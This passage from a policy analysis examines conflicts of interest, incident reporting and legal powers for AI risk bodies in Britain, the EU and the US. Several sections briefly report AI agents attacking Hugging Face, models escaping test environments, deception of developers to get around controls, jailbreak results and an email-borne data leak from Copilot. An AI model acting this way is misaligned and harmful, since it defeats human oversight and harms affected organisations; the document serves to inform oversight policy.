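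The technology secretary, Donelan (2024), replied by letter two weeks later that the government had brought technical experts in-house "without compromising our impartiality". She pointed to AISI, whose researchers had experience at leading AI companies, and added that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. She did not mention red teams or outside critique.

Donelan's answer addresses officials' lack of knowledge, since in-house experts make it easier to notice a misleading claim, but it does less to prevent groupthink. If half a dozen researchers have come from the same two companies, they may all have learned the same tests and the same ideas about what a dangerous model looks like. AISI does not write regulations, but the ministers who do will rely on its findings.

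Suppose a risk body plans to tell ministers that a new model poses a moderate cyber risk. A week before it does, it gives the whole file to a red team of three people who did not work on the assessment. One argues that the rating is too low and another that it is too high. The third lists the missing evidence and checks whether anyone has asked the developer for it. All three send their objections directly to the head of the body, who has to answer in writing.

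A red team would take three skilled people away from other work for a week, so the body could use one only for important decisions. Direct access to the body's leaders matters because managers at the New York Fed weakened individual findings by turning them into a consensus. But a red team reads the same file as everyone else, so it can point out that a test log is missing but can't supply it. A team of people with similar careers may also miss the same things as their colleagues, which is a good reason to include outsiders.

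### Hogarth, Sunak and Clifford

In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce that became AISI. Hogarth and his investment platform had put a lot of money into AI companies. DSIT announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and that measures to manage each possible conflict would apply from his first day.

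The committee questioned Hogarth in public and DSIT's most senior official in private. It was reassured, and reported no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the government's later changes of policy. It also acknowledged that he had lost money by taking the job. But it complained that there was no deadline for confirming the sales and that the public knew too little about the other measures. It recommended that people in prominent AI roles publish an outline of these measures and confirm within six months of appointment that they are complete.

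This is a modest request and would have protected Hogarth too, since outsiders had to rely on the committee's account of a private meeting. But six months is rather long, because someone who joined a risk body in January could advise on several major models before July while still owning shares in one of the developers. A better rule would keep the person out of any decision affecting a company until they no longer owned shares in it.

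Rishi Sunak moved from government to industry. As prime minister, he had persuaded Anthropic and other developers to promise early access to their models. In October 2025, 15 months after leaving office, he became a senior adviser to Anthropic and took a similar role at Microsoft. Under conditions published by the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' jobs, Sunak was not to lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise the company on government contracts until July 2026, two years after he left office. He was also not to use privileged information from his time in office. The committee recognised that the job could appear to give Anthropic unfair access and influence. Sunak said that he would advise on broad economic and geopolitical trends, not on British policy, and would give his pay to a charity he had founded.

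There is no public evidence that Sunak favoured Anthropic while he was prime minister, and giving away the pay weakens any suggestion that he did so for money. The conditions banned him from lobbying ministers for Anthropic, but they could hardly stop him from using what he knew about how ministers think. The committee could only advise, not punish a breach, and the lobbying ban has now expired. The more difficult question is whether ministers in office will treat a company more gently because it might employ them later, and conditions set after they leave would come too late to prevent that.

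Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public research funder, while he held a lobbying job at Anthropic. The science minister set out what happened in a letter of 18 September (McDonald, 2026), replying to questions Onwurah had asked two weeks earlier.

Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July. In August they agreed that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. Anthropic announced the job on 2 September and said it would not conflict with his work at ARIA (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). Four days later, Clifford decided to resign, saying he did not want the job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

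Clifford agreed to stay as ARIA chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months, McDonald banned any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and told ARIA to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Anthropic was already one of ARIA's several AI suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them.

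The department assessed the conflict before the announcement and followed the code of conduct for public boards. Nobody has shown that Clifford passed on any information or steered any money. But the public did not learn of Clifford's plan until more than a month after officials did, and he decided to resign within days. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned). McDonald did not answer directly, although he ordered a review of the department's processes. The Business and Trade Committee had asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict, but the government does not appear to have done so.

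Recusal was a poor fit for this post. Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who recused themselves whenever Anthropic might benefit would have missed a large part of the job. But by joining those discussions, the chair could have learned which ideas Anthropic's rivals were working on. Recusal suits an adviser better when they have one former client and are asked about fifty companies.

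### What personal rules prevent and what they cost

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Hidden interests | The interest itself | Small |
| Divestment (selling the shares) | Gains from helping a company | Friendships, beliefs, hopes of a job | Deters founders and early employees |
| Recusal | A vote on one's own company | Informal influence; decisions about the whole industry | The body loses advice where the person knows most |
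| Cooling-off period | An immediate job as a reward; use of fresh contacts | Later rewards; loyalties of people arriving from industry | Deters specialists who expect to return |
| Secondment rules | A company choosing and paying its own overseers | Loyalty to the employer the person will rejoin | Fewer people with current knowledge |
| Better public pay | Financial pressure to leave for a developer | Ambition, status, friendships | None, but the money has to come from somewhere |
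| Published meeting logs | Secret lobbying | What people said; chance meetings | Small, though some visitors will be less frank |

Declaring interests takes little effort, and the other rules depend on it, because a body can't order the sale of shares it doesn't know about. But experiments give little reason to think that declaring an interest makes advice more honest, so a body that only collects declarations has done little to manage conflicts of interest.

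Divestment is the cleanest remedy for conflicts of interest created by shares, and it matters most for people who run a risk body or sign off its findings. It can be expensive for them. Suppose an engineer owns £2 million of shares in a private AI company and expects them to double. If a risk body offers her £120,000 a year on condition that she sells, she would give up an expected gain of £2 million by accepting. She may refuse, or be unable to find a buyer. The body could still hire her to work on other companies' models, but this would only partly solve the problem, because several large developers might gain from the same lenient finding.

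Cooling-off periods are harder to judge. The study of American bank supervisors found no support for the revolving door as an explanation for leniency, although in theory the hope of a job could make an official lenient. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete for whoever wrote the first AI rules. An official who wanted such a job might do better by writing complicated rules than weak ones. A long ban on all industry work would also be hard on AI researchers, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. It makes more sense to have a narrower rule that bars a tester who assessed a developer's model in the past year from joining that developer for 12 months, with the government paying part of her salary if this leaves her without work.

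Secondments bring in current knowledge, and witnesses told the Lords committee that government needed more staff exchanges. The main question is who pays the seconded staff. Technology companies have reportedly funded the salaries of congressional staff working on AI policy. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise can make offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. This could mean the staff prevented mistakes, or that they protected their sponsors. If the government paid its secondees, chose them itself and kept them away from their employer's models and its rivals' secrets, it would at least remove the most obvious reason for suspicion.

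Higher pay helps with all of this because it lets people afford to make a career of public service. Government can't match a frontier developer's pay, but it may not need to if the work is interesting and the gap is tolerable. Ethics offices also need expertise. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that these offices review AI conflicts less rigorously than conflicts in older industries because they don't know what the various jobs at AI companies involve.

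Meeting logs are worth the effort. Industry's 77 percent share of the Commission's AI meetings is known only because the Commission registers them. British departments publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but a risk body's testers may talk to developers every day without appearing on any list. A useful log would include those technical contacts, with the subject and any documents exchanged, but leave out security details. One of the interviewees expected meeting disclosure to be only slightly effective, which is probably right if nobody reads the log. A parliamentary committee could review it every six months and ask about any large imbalance, such as one company having 40 meetings while the groups representing its users had two.

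### The charge against safety advocates

Some critics think the main danger comes from people who are too worried about AI. The Lords committee heard concerns that views focused on catastrophe, often held by people who had developed the models, dominated the safety debate and distracted from bias, copyright and unreliable systems. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also feared that large companies would distract policymakers with improbable dangers.

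The critics have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and has promised to support political candidates who oppose what it considers misguided regulation. But an anti-monopoly group and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, raised the same worry, so it can't be dismissed as investors' self-interest. The worry also fits the older model of capture, in which a large developer supports rules that hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt it.

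Charities that fund AI safety work use some of the same channels as companies. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI policy fellows in Congress through another organisation. These funders may sincerely want to prevent disasters, but they have a stake in which risks officials take seriously. A researcher whose next grant depends on showing that AI could escape human control has a conflict of interest, even if the risk is real.

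Unlike a technology company, a safety group usually has no unreleased model, so it can exaggerate a danger but can't hide the test results that would settle the question. Industry also employs far more lobbyists than safety groups do. But the balance could be different inside a small risk body, because people who fear a catastrophe may be keener than others to work there for less money. If most of the staff share that fear, they may question alarming results less rigorously than reassuring ones.

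Most of the safeguards can apply to both sides with small changes. Declaration forms should ask about grants and past employers' funders as well as shares. Officials should publish meetings with charities in the same log as meetings with companies, and government should pay for fellows itself, regardless of who offers to sponsor them. An adviser who depends on a safety foundation should stay out of decisions on its grants. Divestment covers less because it removes financial interests but not beliefs, although Hogarth's sales did include companies making safety tools. Where the conflict comes from beliefs, a red team is a better safeguard, as long as one member has to argue that the body is exaggerating the risk.

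## What the laws let a risk body demand and check

Rules for staff and advisers can remove an official's personal stake, but a risk body needs a legal power to demand information if it is to make a company hand over a test log. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers frontier developers, while Britain has not. The three laws differ greatly in what they let officials demand.

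| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers report? | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| What can officials demand? | Documents, and any other information needed to assess compliance | No general power for the office that receives the reports | More, if the new state office writes rules to require it | Nothing; AISI has to ask |
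| Can officials test the model themselves? | Yes | No | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| What is the highest penalty for missing or false information? | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Who protects the body's independence? | The European Commission runs the AI Office; a separate scientific panel has its own rules | An emergency agency under the governor receives reports; an elected attorney general enforces | An office in the state's financial regulator receives reports; an elected attorney general enforces | Ministers |

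SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines.

### The EU's powers to ask and to test

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to supply the technical documents that the act makes it keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. By mid-October 2026 the AI Office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

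Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Office can ask for access through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the results are bad, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

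On paper, this is close to guaranteed access, which in the earlier bargaining example led a body to publish every finding worth publishing. But neither article mentions interviewing engineers or entering a company's offices, and much of what a risk body wants to know happens before the act clearly applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The act's preamble also suggests that a model used only for a company's own internal processes may fall outside the rules. OpenAI attributed the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that it used only in-house, which helps explain why lawyers disagree about whether the act covered it.

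The act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. Members must be independent of every AI provider, publish a declaration of interests and take no instructions from anyone. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and they can ask the Commission to demand information from companies. The panel can balance the information that companies supply, and it has a rare legal route to their records, although its members cannot open those records themselves. It still depends on the Commission, which chooses the experts, decides whether to act on their alerts and has its own conflict of interest because it wants AI investment in Europe.

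### California and New York

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. In this one respect the Californian law goes further than the European one, because it explicitly covers models that no customer can buy. But the company writes the summary, and the office has no power to inspect the model to verify it.

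Ziosi, in the Carnegie report on SB 53, describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. The report argues that California will have to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It discloses that one of its writers now works for the Californian emergency office and another for Anthropic, and that an adviser has since gone to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced the text, but they give an idea of how small the group is that writes about these laws, administers them and works for the companies that have to obey them.

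The difficulty of enforcing a framework that the company wrote came up within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards had not been necessary. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty against any developer under the law so far. A company that writes its own obligations can leave itself room to dispute what they require, and the state has no independent test results it could use to challenge the company's account.

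California's penalties are also small. Suppose a developer gains 50 million, in dollars or euros, by hiding a bad test result. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. Under the EU law, a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times as much, so the maximum fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 4 percent. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company that lied to California would also risk its reputation.

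New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law, but the governor negotiated it down until the two were similar. Its reporting deadline is still shorter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days. The state is also setting up a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that will have power to write rules and will be funded by a compulsory charge on developers. Such a charge is much safer than a fee companies can stop paying, because developers cannot reduce it when they dislike what the office does.

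### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. California's deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July had the act been in force. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would have been 25 July. None of these deadlines would have brought the news sooner.

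Officials lacked the warnings from May and June, when models escaped their test environment and reached the internet. California's definition would probably not have covered these escapes. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control if someone is killed or injured, and harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could cite several of these limits as reasons not to report an agent that escaped a test and did no harm.

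If the definition were widened to include every failed safeguard, a developer might file 4,000 reports a year, and a small office would miss the one that mattered. A two-level rule might work better. Companies would report actual harm and any escape from a test environment within three days. They would also send a monthly count of lesser failures, sorted by type, and the body could pick twenty of those failures to examine in full. Companies would then not be the only ones deciding which near misses deserved attention.

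### The British committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the fullest official account of the gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It lists ten. Three directly concern information: Britain has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no compulsory reporting of incidents. Others, such as the lack of a power to stop a release, concern what happens once the information arrives. The tenth gap is in protection for whistleblowers.

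The committee praises AISI but says that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, including flaws that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway, and asked for a law giving AISI power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws first, or judged the rest tolerable. If AISI had disagreed, it could have objected but not stopped the launch.

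The three information gaps need different laws. A right of access would let AISI start testing on a fixed date without renegotiating. With compulsory incident reports, officials would learn about events they had no reason to ask about. Independent verification is needed for claims such as "our monitoring would detect an escape", because officials could receive these in full and on time and still not know whether they are true. If Parliament only made incident reports compulsory, AISI would have more company-written accounts but no better way to check them.

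The committee also favours looking at a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British law has placed a similar duty on employers since 1974. They must make work as safe as is reasonably practicable and, if prosecuted, must prove that they could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule for AI would reduce a risk body's dependence on information, because missing records would count against the company that failed to keep them. However, it would help mostly after something had gone wrong, and a court case might not reveal a dangerous model until years after its launch.

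The committee's reasoning supports a regulator separate from AISI. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI has relied on. Giving AISI the power to fine the companies it tests would make it hard to do both, because the engineers who now explain their models informally would start bringing lawyers. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar conclusion about enforcement in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examined the whole field, not only frontier models. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee's members want a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the entire AI supply chain.

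### The government's position

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was less open to the idea at his party's conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued there that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. A technology lawyer told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban.

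Narayan's argument about copyright, even if right, is about where companies build models. British hospitals and banks use models that developers trained in America, and officials need information about those models.

The government has made a stronger case for waiting, with less publicity. In April Narayan told Parliament that existing regulators, each expert in its own field, should oversee nearly all AI where people use it, and that AISI's role was to build the evidence. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies without any legal power. A badly designed law could put this testing at risk to gain a right that Britain might struggle to enforce. The prime minister seems to want international agreement first. In the session that Byrne transcribed, Burnham asked for developers to report incidents rapidly and for independent experts to check them, perhaps from inside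 the laboratories. He presented these principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and did not promise a bill.

### The auditors promised to the White House

The American federal government has chosen company promises over law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in which each company promised to set up internal controls and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. A committee of the company's own board would read the auditor's reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

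The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A staff team that watches over the safety of its models; a contract with an outside auditor; a published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
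| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those controls; if possible, a meeting at which independent directors check whether the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will also hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will check, so it could write the standards with that auditor's methods in mind, or ask the auditor to help draft them.

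The companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give specialists six months and full access to its logs, while another might hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the review to documents and exclude internal models. Both could announce a clean audit. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may offer them, but her description of the gap is accurate.

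This is in most respects the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors. Audits of company accounts, which the client also pays for, offer a slightly more hopeful comparison. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring them, required the lead partner to rotate and created a public board to inspect their work. The accord includes the board committee but not the inspectors or the limits on other business.

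A public body could inspect the auditors. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the American testing centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But its independence is in some doubt, because its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An inspector that answers to the politicians who negotiated the accord may be reluctant to say publicly that the accord isn't working.

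Even a perfect audit would not make a company act on the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made this point to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Outside testers can find faults, but someone also has to set standards of measurement, report failed checks to the people affected and require the company to fix the faults. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The bill would stop a company from ending the arrangement at will, but the company could still choose a friendly evaluator unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

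### A regulator, with the testers inside or outside it

The best argument for a statutory regulator is that it can ask every developer the same questions, compare the answers, test the model and stop a release, and that ministers or judges can hold it to account for its decisions. No volunteer evaluator can stop a release or be held to account in this way. A company that disagrees with the regulator has to appeal in public instead of quietly becoming less helpful.

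Critics argue that a central regulator is easy to capture. A developer that wants weaker checks has to persuade only one office, and any concession it wins applies nationwide. Companies also have the most to gain from each decision and will attend every consultation, while the public will not. The history of the FAA and of Japan's nuclear agency supports this argument. But a company that faces no regulator already has what it would gain by capturing one, which the critics sometimes overlook.

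A second design keeps the testing institute and gives enforcement to a different body. AISI is already on what *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) calls "a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. Separating the two roles would let AISI keep learning things that companies might hide from an enforcer.

American aviation has used this idea since 1976. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator, the FAA, normally does not penalise it. The FAA pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots would not confess to the agency that could take away their licences. An AI version could collect reports of failed safeguards and near escapes from developers that would not volunteer them to a regulator.

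The weakness is the separation between AISI and the regulator. If AISI passed everything on, companies would treat telling AISI something as telling the regulator. If AISI could choose what to pass on, it would have the familiar incentive to withhold a worrying result to protect its access. The Lords exchange about Fable and Mythos suggests how this could happen, although in June there was no regulator for AISI to tell.

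A written list of the findings that AISI must refer to the regulator would settle most cases in advance. It might include any model that gives usable help with a mass-casualty weapon, any escape from a test environment and any safeguard that the company has failed to fix within 30 days. Everything else could stay confidential. Developers would know which findings would be referred, and AISI's staff would not have to decide, a week before a launch, whether a finding justified a dispute with the company. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would require two sets of experts, which is a serious drawback when there are so few. The regulator could borrow testers for particular cases, but that would blur the separation.

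### Licensed private verifiers

A third design leaves the checking to private firms. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed it in 2019 and called it regulatory markets. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as an upper limit on how often a model gives dangerous help. It would then license private regulators that showed they could deliver those results. Each developer would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete.

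The proposal has practical advantages over government testing. Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to those at frontier developers, and they can change a test in a week when a government might need a consultation. Competition encourages them to invent cheaper and better methods. The government would have to supervise perhaps five verifiers instead of testing every model, and it could compare them. If one firm's clients kept having accidents, officials would know which verifier to investigate. In theory, a developer that wanted to capture the system would also have to win over several organisations.

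The reply is that the developer doesn't have to win verifiers over, because they seek its business. With only about half a dozen large clients available, a verifier that lost one might lose a fifth of its income. If it gains a reputation for strictness, the others may leave too. Some versions of the system add to this pressure by rewarding certified companies. A 2025 California bill would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a private body had certified their models, so a lenient certificate would have helped them in court as well as in advertising.

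Europe has long used licensed private firms to verify medical devices. One of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women until 2010. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP regularly but announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such a firm had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the products themselves, although it had to act if it had evidence of a fault. New European rules adopted that year made unannounced visits compulsory. This addresses the hiding of evidence, but manufacturers still choose the firms that inspect them.

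Supervision, which is supposed to prevent this, brings back the original problem. To notice that a verifier is lenient, officials need to know what a strict one would have found, which requires access to some models and the skill to test them. Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives had the same difficulty. Any private market would therefore need a small public testing team behind it, and the office that grants the licences would be as central, and as worth lobbying, as the regulator the market was meant to replace.

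Rubio-Licht reports two industry proposals that resemble this design. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and government supervises. Elon Musk has called for rival developers to test each other's models. Testing by rivals would help with faults in one company's product, but not with weaknesses that all the companies share.

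Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the British financial regulator can order a report on a bank by a "skilled person", usually from a private firm, at the bank's expense. The regulator decides what the report must cover and can appoint the expert itself, and the expert reports to the regulator. Ofcom has a similar power over online platforms. This arrangement gets little attention in the AI debate, but applying it to AI developers would give a risk body access to experts paid at private rates, without letting developers look for a sympathetic one.

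The evidence from Gujarat supports the same conclusion. Its auditors were private firms both before and after the reform that made them far more truthful. So whether the verifier is public or private seems to matter less than whether the company can choose it and stop paying it. The section 166 model addresses the company's power to choose the verifier, and a levy like New York's would address its power to stop paying.

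### When a legal power is not enough

A power to demand documents works only if officials know what to demand. Suppose a risk body orders a developer to produce all its records of test failures in June. It receives three million lines of logs, one of which records an outbound connection that should have been impossible. An engineer who had run such tests would search for that first, while a generalist would read the company's two-page summary at the front. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was in much the same position as the generalist. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the skills to do the job.

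Some demands need less expertise to check than others. A body could ask for two versions of the same document, such as the risk report before and after the lawyers edited it, or for the ten test results that most worried the company's own staff. It could ask a named engineer to explain them in person and sign the explanation. The engineer would then be personally responsible for false answers, as managers who deal with Ofcom can already be. A team with little expertise still could not do the work of an expert one, but the company would find it harder to overwhelm that team with documents.

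The other limit is geography. The Commons committee notes that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The EU deals with this by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the Union and obey the act if they want to sell there. Britain could set the same condition, but its market is much smaller, and a company could respond to a demand it disliked by launching its next model in Britain six months late. Ministers who want British firms to have the newest tools might then blame the regulator. The condition would hardly work for open-weight models, since anyone in Britain could download one from a developer that had never done business there.

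Another government may also object. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. If a British law had required the companies to share them, they would have had to choose between the two governments, and would probably have obeyed the White House.

Britain could get some of the information from the European Commission, which has more leverage over the companies. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential material with regulatory authorities in other countries, once the two sides have agreed on how to protect it. British officials might then see what OpenAI told the Commission without having to compel OpenAI themselves. But AISI is not a regulatory authority, so Britain may have to create one before it can request the material.

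## Information that does not come through the companies

Any information the European Commission passed to Britain would usually have come from a developer's answer to a question. A risk body can also gather information from other sources to balance what companies tell it, but few of these sources can see the same evidence as the company.

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon | How it can be wrong | Whose interest it carries |
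|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own tests of released models | Abilities and weak safeguards | Days or weeks after release | Testers miss what they don't try | The government's, including its hopes for national firms |
| Incident reports | Harm that has already happened | Weeks or years after release | Most victims never report, and the cause is hard to prove | Victims who want redress; firms that sell protection |
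| Academic and civil-society research | Patterns across many models | Months or years after release | The models are often out of date | Funders, careers, campaigns |
| Employees | Training, internal models, ignored warnings | Before release, if they speak | One person sees only part of a company | Beliefs, grievances, new employers |
| Partner institutes abroad | Tests the body has not run | Whenever the partner shares them | Partners may rely on the same company briefings | The partner's government |
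| Chips, data centres and electricity | The scale of training | Often months before a model exists | Nobody outside can see what the chips computed | Local campaigners; analysts who sell the data |

### Testing models after release

A risk body doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using a common trick for getting around safeguards, its testers got the most secure DeepSeek model to comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models they tested for comparison complied with 8 percent.

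The result suited the American government, and the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, presented it as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. That justifies checking the result rather than ignoring it, and anyone can check it by downloading the same model and repeating the test. CAISI's interest therefore matters less here than it would if only CAISI had the model.

Closed models are harder to test this way. A developer can change a model overnight, so a second team may not be testing the same model. The developer can also close the body's account, though it would have difficulty justifying that. Customers see the model with its safeguards switched on, while the developer's own staff may be using a version without them.

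### Reports from people who saw the harm

Hospitals can discover harms that no developer tested for. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet. He replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning, but this doesn't show what it had told the patient. Only he and OpenAI could have had a record of the conversation, so a risk body may still need information from the company to investigate a hospital's report.

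In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15 percent of American high-school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The survey could include cases that nobody reported to a teacher, though some students may have been repeating rumours about the same picture.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about harms to people who may not know that an AI system was involved. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A developer's safety tests would be unlikely to reveal either problem, because the harm depends on how a prison or an employer uses the model.

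Security firms are often quicker. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that an attacker could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data by sending an email, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Aim sells protection for AI systems, so it gains when customers worry about such flaws, but Microsoft confirmed this one was real by fixing it. Victims can be quicker still, as Hugging Face was in July.

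The number of reports is a poor measure of harm. If hospitals report 20 cases in May and 60 in June, after a television programme about chatbots, the number of injuries may not have changed. A risk body would do better to ask a fixed sample of hospitals the same questions every month, including those with nothing to report.

### Academic and civil-society research

Outside researchers can make comparisons that the companies don't want to make. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst program was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. The researchers needed only ordinary access to the programs and their own balanced set of photographs. One of the programs came from Microsoft, and Gebru was working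 for Microsoft's research arm, so a tie to a company doesn't always silence a researcher.

Many other flaws never reach anyone who could act on them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that independent evaluators lack legal protection and a standard way to report what they find. As a result, many keep a flaw to themselves, or tell one developer when several have the same problem. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, written promises from developers not to punish good-faith research, and a central office to pass each report to every affected company. A risk body could run that office and receive the reports at the same time as the companies, without having to ask them what outsiders had found.

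### What commenters tell American agencies

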